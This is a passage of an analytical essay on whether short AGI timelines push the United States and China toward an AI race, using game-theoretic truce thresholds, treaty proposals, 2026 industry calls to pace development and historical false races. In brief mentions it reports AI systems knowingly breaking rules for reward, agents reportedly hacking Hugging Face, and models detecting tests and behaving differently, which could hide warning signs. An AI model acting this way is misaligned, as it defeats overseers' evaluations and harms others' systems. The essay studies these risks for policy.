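The protection fades as AGI gets closer because a cheat suffers the loss D only if the other country discovers the cheating and joins the race before AGI arrives. When arrival is imminent, AGI will almost certainly come while the cheat is still racing alone, so h is close to 1. The left side then falls toward zero however large D is, and the right side rises toward 2 + G.

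The result changes if racing alone is also dangerous. Let E be the loss a country expects if AGI arrives while it is racing in secret. The right side of the condition becomes (T − R) + h(G − E). If D and E are both 10, the truce holds for a prize G of up to about 31 points with a three-year median and about 12 with a one-year median. As AGI becomes imminent, this limit falls toward 8 but no lower. At that point a government is in effect choosing once, between 3 points for restraint and 5 + G − 10 for racing alone, so restraint is better if G is below 8.

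So a truce can survive a very short timeline if each government believes it would endanger itself by racing alone. A short timeline can itself support that belief. An official who expects AGI in three years has much less reason to assume that somebody will have learned to control it by then than one who expects it in 20. The shorter timeline lowers his δ but probably raises his E.

But both governments have to believe in the danger. Fortune (2026) describes the long-held view that pausing AI development would hand China an advantage, which is hardest to answer if Beijing thinks AGI will be easy to control. Beijing's E would then be near zero, and fear in Washington would not restrain it. A truce would need inspections good enough to sustain it in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a government should race if it is certain that its rival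 will race regardless. They reply that no government is certain to race, and that its decision can be influenced.

A rival can also endanger a lone racer. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other with the threat of "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which each would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, using covert sabotage and cyberattacks first and missiles only as a last resort. This would raise a cheat's E even if AGI were easy to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could work until better algorithms and chips make large, easily targeted data centres unnecessary. If laboratories became secure against hackers, only missiles would be left, and a mistaken belief about what was in a data centre could start a war.

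### Would governments take the gamble?

Rendall and colleagues list three risks of a race: that a rival overtakes you, that the race leads to war, and that everyone loses control of AI. The first reduces the expected value of G, since the United States might start a race and come second. A race makes war more likely partly because armies would automate faster, leaving less time for decisions in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might enter a confrontation believing it was ahead.

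On loss of control, they cite the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 40 per cent of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also note that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get a reward, and cite reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that control is difficult today, but it doesn't establish what a government's E would be for a much more capable system.

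Even officials who take the danger seriously might race. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare the choice to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. In the notation used here, they would rank G above E. Other officials might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see no danger in racing, but also no reason for a preventive war.

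Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about controlling AI, because no state benefits when a rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make a failed truce less disastrous, but sharing a complete solution would also remove a reason to keep the truce. If E fell from 10 to zero in the example, the largest tolerable prize would drop from 31 to 21 with a three-year median, and to zero as AGI became imminent. Sharing evidence that systems are hard to control would not weaken the truce in this way.

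### Bargaining in a hurry

Reciprocity keeps an agreement going, but the two governments first have to agree on its terms. James Fearon's article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that a long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but also encourages each side to bargain harder, since better terms are worth more if the agreement will last. States that expect to deal with each other for decades may therefore put off a deal that both want.

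Suppose Washington and Beijing are considering two versions of an AI agreement. One gives Washington 4 points a year and Beijing 2, and the other reverses these numbers. Without an agreement, each gets 1. If Washington holds out for another year instead of accepting the worse version, it loses 1 point. If Beijing then gives way, Washington gains 2 points in every later year until AGI arrives.

| Median arrival time | Further years expected | Chance of Beijing giving way that justifies holding out |
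|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 28 | 2% |
| 3 years | 3.8 | 13% |
| 1 year | 1 | 50% |

If the median forecast puts AGI 20 years away, Washington should hold out for a concession when there is even the slightest chance of one, but if the median is one year, it should settle unless there is at least a 50% chance that Beijing will give way. A belief that AGI is near could therefore lead to a deal sooner, but it would also make each side more likely to cheat after signing.

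Disagreement about timelines would also put the more worried government at a disadvantage. If Washington expects AGI in three years and Beijing in 20, Beijing can wait longer for a deal, so Washington would probably have to accept worse terms or offer something else, such as chips. The example also assumes that waiting doesn't change either side's strength. An American official who expects a much larger lead next year has a reason to delay, as Aschenbrenner recommends.

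### Treaties that wait for a warning sign

Different timelines are less of an obstacle if an agreement restricts development only when danger appears. A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post proposed such a treaty, in which Trump and Xi would promise that neither country would develop unsafe AI. The treaty would limit development only when models came too close to causing global threats, such as a loss of human control. The existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would have to admit China, would judge whether a model was safe. The two governments would enforce these judgments through equal controls on computing power, which would replace the current American export controls.

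A treaty that takes effect only if AGI approaches solves a problem for Beijing in particular. If Beijing's median is 20 years, it sees a 16 per cent chance that AGI arrives within five years, so a five-year pause starting now looks like a large sacrifice for protection it probably won't need. The conditional treaty would probably require no sacrifice from it in those years. Washington, with a three-year median, sees a 69 per cent chance and would expect the limits to apply soon, but neither government would have to accept the other's forecast to sign.

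However, a conditional treaty's limits would start when everyone can see that AGI is near, which is also when short timelines make cheating most tempting for each government. The warning that AGI is near would have to come early enough for both governments to stop and check on each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, so the warning might not come at all. A laboratory could also avoid the test by keeping its best model secret.

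Other proposals would take effect at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the computation used in training, but leave today's AI applications available. Because the parties don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips. A fixed limit on computation is easier to check than a judgment about danger, but governments would have to accept it before seeing a clear warning sign.

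A common objection to either kind of treaty is that there is no time to develop a way of checking compliance. The AI Futures Project estimates that developing the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take up to two years. If it took the full two years, a government with a three-year median for AGI would see a 37 per cent chance that AGI arrived first, and one with a one-year median would see a 75 per cent chance. The objection is therefore strong for someone who expects AGI next year, but for someone with a three-year median it is a reason to start work immediately, before any treaty exists.

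Katzke and Futerman think much of the checking would need no new equipment, since satellites can see the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would require. They rely on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. They argue that superintelligence would meet both conditions until someone built it. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful about AI, which they place in a "dead zone" where inspections would expose too many military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware.

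The two pairs disagree less than it seems, because Vaynman and Volpe mostly discuss AI that armies and companies already use, while Katzke and Futerman discuss a few giant training projects. But Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence with far less computing power, or across many small sites. A pause of many years would give developers time to learn how to do this.

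### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They use "automated AI development" to mean AI that does AI research.

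The signatories asked Washington to help build the means of slowing down, but they didn't ask for a pause and made no direct request to Beijing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they believe that no single company or country can slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed this position as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it predicted that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and it offered to help with work led by the American government. This position is close to a conditional treaty that would begin with preparation and add limits later.

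Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observes that the companies have a prisoner's dilemma of their own. A government that set the same pace for all of them would remove each company's fear that its competitors would keep going if it slowed down. Their support for such a rule doesn't prove that they fear AGI, since a leading company might also welcome rules that stopped others from catching up. But a company that only wanted to keep its lead would have little reason to draw attention to the danger of its own product.

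Amodei went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI's self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI laboratories, companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Only the third would require anything of Beijing. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

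Trump rejected the idea within two days. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead. The New York Times report they cite is headlined "Trump says a smart president is all that's needed to rein in A.I." But his administration had shown that it could hold back a model. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

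Beijing has not replied directly, and its closest statements are more general. Xi's calls for human control over AI and the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion did not propose a slower pace. So neither government has accepted that AGI being near is a reason to slow down, despite the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, also argues for staying ahead. In an essay about two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial lead in computing power, and that America's main task is to avoid squandering it. Restraint and staying ahead are compatible if a lead gives the United States time to slow down safely. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety.

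Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. China would have to let America pull far ahead without attacking, and then accept American terms. Washington would also have to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. A Chinese official might reasonably conclude that he was being asked to slow down so that America could win. An offer to limit both countries equally would be easier to believe, but American companies would have to give up more, because they are ahead.

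### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that moving quickly could make the world more stable. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has or intends to do with it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position between 1945 and 1962 and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition that both sides could observe would shorten the dangerous period.

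Kreps also expects AGI to help governments once it arrives. Leaders could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and to anticipate how an opponent might interpret a move. If governments and companies in different countries ran simulations with shared rules and formats, their forecasts might converge, making each side less likely to misread the other.

Her argument is about a risk that grows with every year of waiting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention Nick Bostrom's distinction between this kind of risk and the risk of taking a particular step. Losing control of AGI is mostly a risk of the second kind, and less preparation increases it. Suppose uncertainty brings a 1 per cent chance of war each year. If AGI is 20 years away, halving the wait cuts the total chance of war from about 18 to 10 per cent, so going faster is worthwhile unless it adds more than about 9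 percentage points to the risk of losing control. If AGI is three years away, halving the wait cuts the chance of war by only about 1.5 points.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so her case is much stronger for someone who shares that view than for someone who expects it by 2029. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the opposing essay in the collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition is already leading companies to cut corners. Outside experts often get days or weeks to test a new model, while companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do.

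Kreps also assumes that each government can see roughly how far the other has got, from published test results and the size of its computing facilities. She concedes that this creates "a genuine prisoner's dilemma", because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival puts itself at a disadvantage. A race would give both sides more reason to hide their work. Monitoring could supply the information she wants without either side speeding up, and it would also let the two governments check that both were holding back.

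## Can belief in a near arrival bring about the race it predicts?

When Washington and Beijing can't check on each other, each has to act on what it expects, and its actions may make the expectation come true. In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

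Beliefs about AGI could come true in three ways:

1. Investors and researchers who expect AGI soon put their money and careers into it, so it arrives sooner.
2. Each government races because it expects the other to race.
3. One government's talk and preparations persuade the other, which had no plan to race, to start.

Extra money and talent could make the forecast of AGI itself come true, whereas mutual suspicion and provocation produce a race and could do so even if AGI were fifty years away. Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy must start out as a false belief, so if AGI would have arrived in 2029 whatever anyone said, a forecast of 2029 would be correct but not self-fulfilling.

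### How much trust restraint requires

The 42 per cent confidence that Washington needed in the earlier example comes from a general formula. Suppose a government can either race from the start or play Grim, without knowing which its rival has chosen. If the rival plays Grim, the totals already worked out for keeping and breaking a truce make holding back better by

(R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T.

If the rival races, holding back costs P − S once, and after that both race. The government should therefore hold back only if its confidence that the rival is playing Grim is above

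p* = (P − S) / [(R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T + (P − S)].

With the invented payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this simplifies to h/(2 − 3h), where h is the chance that AGI arrives within one response time.

| Median arrival time (M) | Response time (L) | Arrival chance (h) | Confidence needed (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 year | 3% | 2% |
| 3 years | 1 year | 21% | 15% |
| 3 years | 2 years | 37% | 42% |
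| 2 years | 2 years | 50% | 100% |

In the first row, a government should hold back even if it is nearly sure that its rival will race, because it loses 1 point if it is exploited once and would gain about 55 points more from a working truce than from racing. In the last row, it gains nothing by holding back even if it trusts its rival completely.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. Suppose both have a median forecast of three years to AGI and a two-year response time. If each is 60 per cent confident that the other will show restraint, they keep a truce. If each is only 30 per cent confident, they race, even though their forecasts, payoffs and laboratories are the same as in the first case. As timelines shorten, racing becomes the best reply to more of the beliefs a government might have about its rival, and eventually to all of them.

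### The runway

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that confidence in a rival could also collapse suddenly, starting from the example of nuclear physics. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its national income on an atomic bomb and still not had one by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that thousands of people could work on at the same time.

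Levin and Maas call this condition a runway. A government on a runway can "sprint", or speed up development by spending more. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of American national income in their peak years, a share worth about $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas wrote.

Before AGI research reaches the runway, the point from which a government could sprint to AGI, restraint is fairly easy because breaking an agreement brings only modest short-term advantages, such as better tools for cyberattacks. But each government keeps reassessing whether it could sprint. Once it thinks it could, it realises that its rival may think the same, and it may start sprinting to avoid coming second, even if it isn't sure that research has reached the runway. Levin and Maas think this would push states into all-out competition even if none of them wanted AGI in order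 to dominate anyone.

Seeing a runway raises the confidence a government needs in its rival and lowers the confidence it has. Suppose Washington has a median estimate of 20 years until AGI and a response time of two years, and is 50 per cent confident in Beijing. It needs only 4 per cent, so the truce is very safe. Then its scientists report a breakthrough. Its median falls to three years, which raises the confidence it needs to 42 per cent. It also guesses that Beijing's scientists have told their leaders the same thing, which lowers its confidence to 30 per cent. Washington now has less confidence than it needs, so it races, even though Beijing has done nothing.

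Levin and Maas describe the situation on the runway as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, which seems too strong. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years and Apollo about eight. A rival that noticed a sprint of that length in its first year could still respond, so the threat of retaliation would have some deterrent effect unless the sprint stayed hidden. The inference from "we can sprint" to "they can sprint" is also weaker when one side is short of chips, as China is.

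Levin and Maas were also wrong about who would pay for a sprint, which they defined as a project ten to a hundred times larger than existing ones. They thought only a few rich states could afford one. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. By Graylin's count, American companies now commit about ten times as much each year as Levin and Maas had in mind for a sprint. Much of this money goes to serving customers, but governments watching for a sprint can no longer assume that only a government could start one.

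### Does the belief draw in money?

Some investors do say they are investing because of AGI or the race. *Situational Awareness* made an investment case as well as a political one, and soon after publishing it Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund of the same name. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion and mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. That is a tiny fraction of what the technology companies spend.

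*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) points to Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed. Its promoters justified it by the need to stay competitive in the AI race. *Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) similarly argues that warnings of all-powerful AI encourage countries to compete for the technology and investors to fund it, and weaken the case for regulating the companies that build it.

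None of this shows what the companies would have spent if nobody had expected AGI. A chief executive who wants $500 billion will use whatever argument his listeners like, and in Washington that argument is often competition with China. Low long-term interest rates suggest that most investors don't expect AGI soon, though a few enthusiasts could still direct a great deal of money.

More money brings AGI sooner only if the remaining problems are ones that money can solve. Levin and Maas recall the saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Extra data centres could have a large effect if AGI mostly needs computing power, but may do little if it needs an idea that nobody has had. Suppose AGI is six years away at present spending, and belief in AGI brings in four times as much computing power. If this doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, the wait falls to three years. For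 a government with a two-year response time, the confidence needed for restraint then rises from 15 to 42 per cent. Investors in California could therefore make a truce harder to keep without thinking about China.

A forecast can also change what people do without coming true. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that predictions of imminent AGI were badly wrong but influential, "not in a good way". Sceptics have misjudged progress too, for example in their forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad. But even if Marcus is right about the dates, the predictions may have helped cause a race.

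### The story of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of an AI race and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which could lead developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the story had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation.

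Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence comes "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States. He also co-wrote the 2026 study on which Transformer based its account of how technology companies have used the race in their lobbying. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, has received more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI.

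Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Politicians in both parties talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China". It argues that this language has led the United States to give up regulation at home.

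Studies of rhetoric can show who tells a story and who gains from it, but not that the tellers are insincere or that a speech changed a policy. Transformer accepts that some of the tellers have legitimate concerns.

Much of this rhetoric doesn't depend on a short timeline either. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that supporters of racing usually claim China would race whatever the United States did. Someone who is sure of that has no confidence that Beijing would hold back, so racing is the best reply whether AGI is three years away or thirty. He also separates three claims that supporters tend to run together: that AI could in principle give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States could get such an AI soon, and that trying to get it would be the best option given how China would react. Mateusz thinks the 2024 congressional commission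 that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" skipped the third claim, and that following its advice might well trigger the arms race it was meant to answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how a speech could have this effect. Suppose Beijing has a 20-year median forecast for AGI, a two-year response time and the more tempting payoffs, 11 for racing alone and −6 for holding back alone. It should then hold back only if it is at least 26 per cent confident that Washington would keep a truce, and it starts at 50 per cent. An American leader then promises global dominance in AI. Beijing thinks the chance of such a speech is 90 per cent if Washington is bent on racing and 30 per cent if Washington would keep a truce, since the leader might only want to please voters. Its confidence falls to 25 per cent, so it should race, although its AGI forecast has not changed. With the original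 payoffs, Beijing would need only 4 per cent confidence, and the speech would not change its decision.

### How China has reacted

The effect of American statements on Chinese debate is hard to observe, but Samm Sacks heard of one instance. She was in Shanghai for a conference in July 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her group that the opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

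In the United States, the race causes similar trouble for people who want to cooperate. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026 to call for international rules on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that American politicians who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. An official in either capital who privately favours restraint therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and each side hears mostly from the other's hawks. Yet a few months after Sanders's event, the two governments began an official dialogue on AI.

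Chinese actions that look like a response to the United States are easy to find. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 1 trillion yuan investment programme at the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. Levin and Maas list sudden nationalistic changes in AI policy among the signs that a government thinks it is on the runway. Both moves could be such signs, but they also have other possible explanations. A bank lends to industries that the state favours, and a government whose chip supply American officials had restricted might worry about its engineers whatever it thought about AGI.

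Chip controls have probably changed Chinese behaviour more than any speech has. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But they also made that innovation take more resources. At a Johns Hopkins University debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that Chinese developers had to use twice the power to get the same results. The controls may thus have strengthened China's motive to race while reducing its ability to do so.

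Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which increasingly aggressive US measures to hold back Chinese AI corner China and lead it to seek leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. On this account, controls meant to win an AI race could make the rivalry more dangerous even if China never tried to build AGI. Beijing's threat of "necessary measures" after the November curbs fits this pattern, though Xi met Trump two days later.

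China has apparently not started a sprint. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. If four years of chip controls and two years of openly declared racing were enough to provoke a sprint, some sign of one should probably have appeared by now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet, although some people already believed there was. Arbel and Tokson took a similar view in *The AI Race Isn't Real* in May 2026.

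One reason may be that influential Chinese scientists disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it, and he and Andrew Yao think an AGI would need a body to act in the physical world. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear American data centres. If Chinese leaders came to think that scaling would lead to AGI, they would find those data centres much more threatening.

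### Races against a rival that wasn't there

Governments have raced before against rivals that were imaginary or far behind. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) recounts two such cases as a warning to people who work on AI.

The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In 1939, fearing a German bomb, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on chain reactions. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. The following June, Germany decided against one. Its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its arms factories needed the materials and workers. The first chain reaction, in Chicago, came six months after that decision, so most of the Manhattan Project took place after Germany had dropped out. Belfield guesses that the project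 brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

The scientists' belief about Germany never came true. The United States instead ended up in a race with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of spies inside the American project.

A reader of Belfield's post objected that hindsight can be unfair to the scientists. Nobody in 1941 could rule out a German bomb, and a world in which only Hitler had one was worth a great effort to avoid. Belfield agrees that they were arguably right at the time. The formula for p* gives the same result. If holding back alone brings −20 points instead of 0, with a three-year median and a one-year response time, the confidence needed for restraint rises from 15 to 79 per cent. Describing China as a threat to America's survival therefore has much the same effect on the calculation as shortening the timeline, so it matters a great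 deal whether the description is accurate.

The American false alarm over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, known as the missile gap, came closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1957 the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, claimed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had given American planners reason to believe in the gap by falsely boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

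Belfield thinks the American sprint brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years. The Soviet Union did build a large missile force, but only after the United States had one. It might have done so anyway, since it had the technology and other reasons to want the weapons, and nobody can say how much of its build-up was a response to the American one.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that he and a colleague in their late twenties never joined RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. They had a short strategic horizon and were sure they knew something outsiders didn't, and Belfield finds the parallel with today's AI community uncomfortable.

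Better information did not end either race. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project after learning, in the autumn of 1944, that there was no German programme to deter. The United States didn't slow its missile programme in 1961. By then, both projects had budgets, staff and supporters with their own reasons to continue. Announcing the truth could even be provocative. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a Pentagon official, made clear in a speech that Washington knew there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the speech looked like an attempt to humiliate him. Nine days later the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history.

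A Soviet mistake from the 1970s bears most directly on treaties. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had closed the American programme, but the convention had no inspections that could have shown this. Moscow needed no talk of a race to assume that its rival would do what it would have done itself. Levin and Maas expect similar reasoning on the runway.

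These cases do not show that governments usually exaggerate. Belfield says he chose them as cautionary tales and did not try to establish how common such errors are. American officials made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Another important difference is that the wartime and Soviet programmes were secret, while Chinese AI laboratories publish many of their models.

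### Would the race happen anyway?

Companies would compete over AI even if nobody in Washington or Beijing had heard of AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a study arguing that the race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same point in the title of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds that little except money and physics limits either.

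If he is right, correcting Washington's view of China might not change the speed of development much. A company that fears losing customers to a domestic competitor will keep buying chips. But commercial rivalry and belief in AGI are hard to separate. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, a company founded to build AGI, while Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total. Some of that difference comes from America's deeper capital markets, and some may come from American investors' belief in AGI.

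China's AI programme also has causes of its own. China published its plan to lead in AI in 2017, when few officials anywhere expected AGI soon, and its Made in China 2025 strategy, announced in 2015, already aimed at making more of its own chips. AI Plus resembles the 2015 Internet Plus initiative and also responds to China's slowing economy and ageing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party thinks about AI in much the same practical way as it did six years ago. If American talk had changed Beijing's aims, one would expect a clearer change in its approach.

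Forecasts of danger can also produce caution. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that fails because people act on it. The missile gap led to one kind of caution too. Belfield points out that four founding works on arms control, linked to a seminar at Harvard and MIT, appeared in 1960 and 1961. Some of the participants went into government and later contributed to the first nuclear arms control agreement between the superpowers, in 1972, eleven years after the last of those works. But a government whose median forecast puts AGI three years away would see only about an 8 per cent chance of AGI taking that long.

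The employees of AI companies who called for pacing in 2026 reacted faster. Their fear rested on rapid progress towards AI that does AI research, so the same belief that makes some officials want to race made them ask for ways to slow down. But warnings can also encourage what they warn against. According to a comment on Belfield's post, Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme before the Second World War because Western writers were warning about such weapons and asking for a ban. Japanese officials presumably concluded that the weapons were worth having. A Chinese official could read an American essay on the dangers of superintelligence in the same way.

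### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Several well-known forecasters pushed back their dates for AGI during 2025. If such forecasts drive investment, companies whose leaders talk most about AGI should have trimmed their spending plans more than companies with similar revenue that talk about it less. If spending instead followed the number of paying customers, commercial demand would explain it better. The share of computing power that each company uses for training would also help distinguish the two explanations, since serving customers requires no belief in AGI.

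The organisers of a game like RAND's Breakwater could test the role of mutual suspicion by telling half the players that the median forecast puts AGI three years away and the other half that it is 20 years away, then asking each player before every move how likely the other side is to hold back. The threshold predicts that players with the same confidence, say 30 per cent, will race in the first group and hold back in the second. If both groups behave alike, timelines matter less than the arithmetic here suggests, though players may not act as presidents would.

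The order of events is the best evidence of whether American announcements have provoked China to race. Belfield suggests watching whether researchers stop publishing, where computing power is going, and how much governments spend on particular projects. If the announcements did provoke China, changes in these should come after them and exceed what Beijing does for other industries it favours, such as electric cars or robotics. Changes that began earlier, or were no larger for AI than for batteries, would point to ordinary industrial policy.

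Levin and Maas go further and propose that researchers regularly publish estimates of how near the field is to a runway. Everyone could then see whether a sprint made sense, including a government looking for the right moment to begin one. They accept this risk because they think it would be worse for governments to guess in private.

Timing limits how much any of this can help. Rotblat worked on the Manhattan Project, which the German threat was supposed to justify, but he did not learn that Germany had no bomb programme until more than two years after it had decided against one. If a government's median forecast put AGI three years away, and it had to wait as long as Rotblat did to learn the truth about its rival, its forecast would imply about a 40 per cent chance that AGI arrived first.
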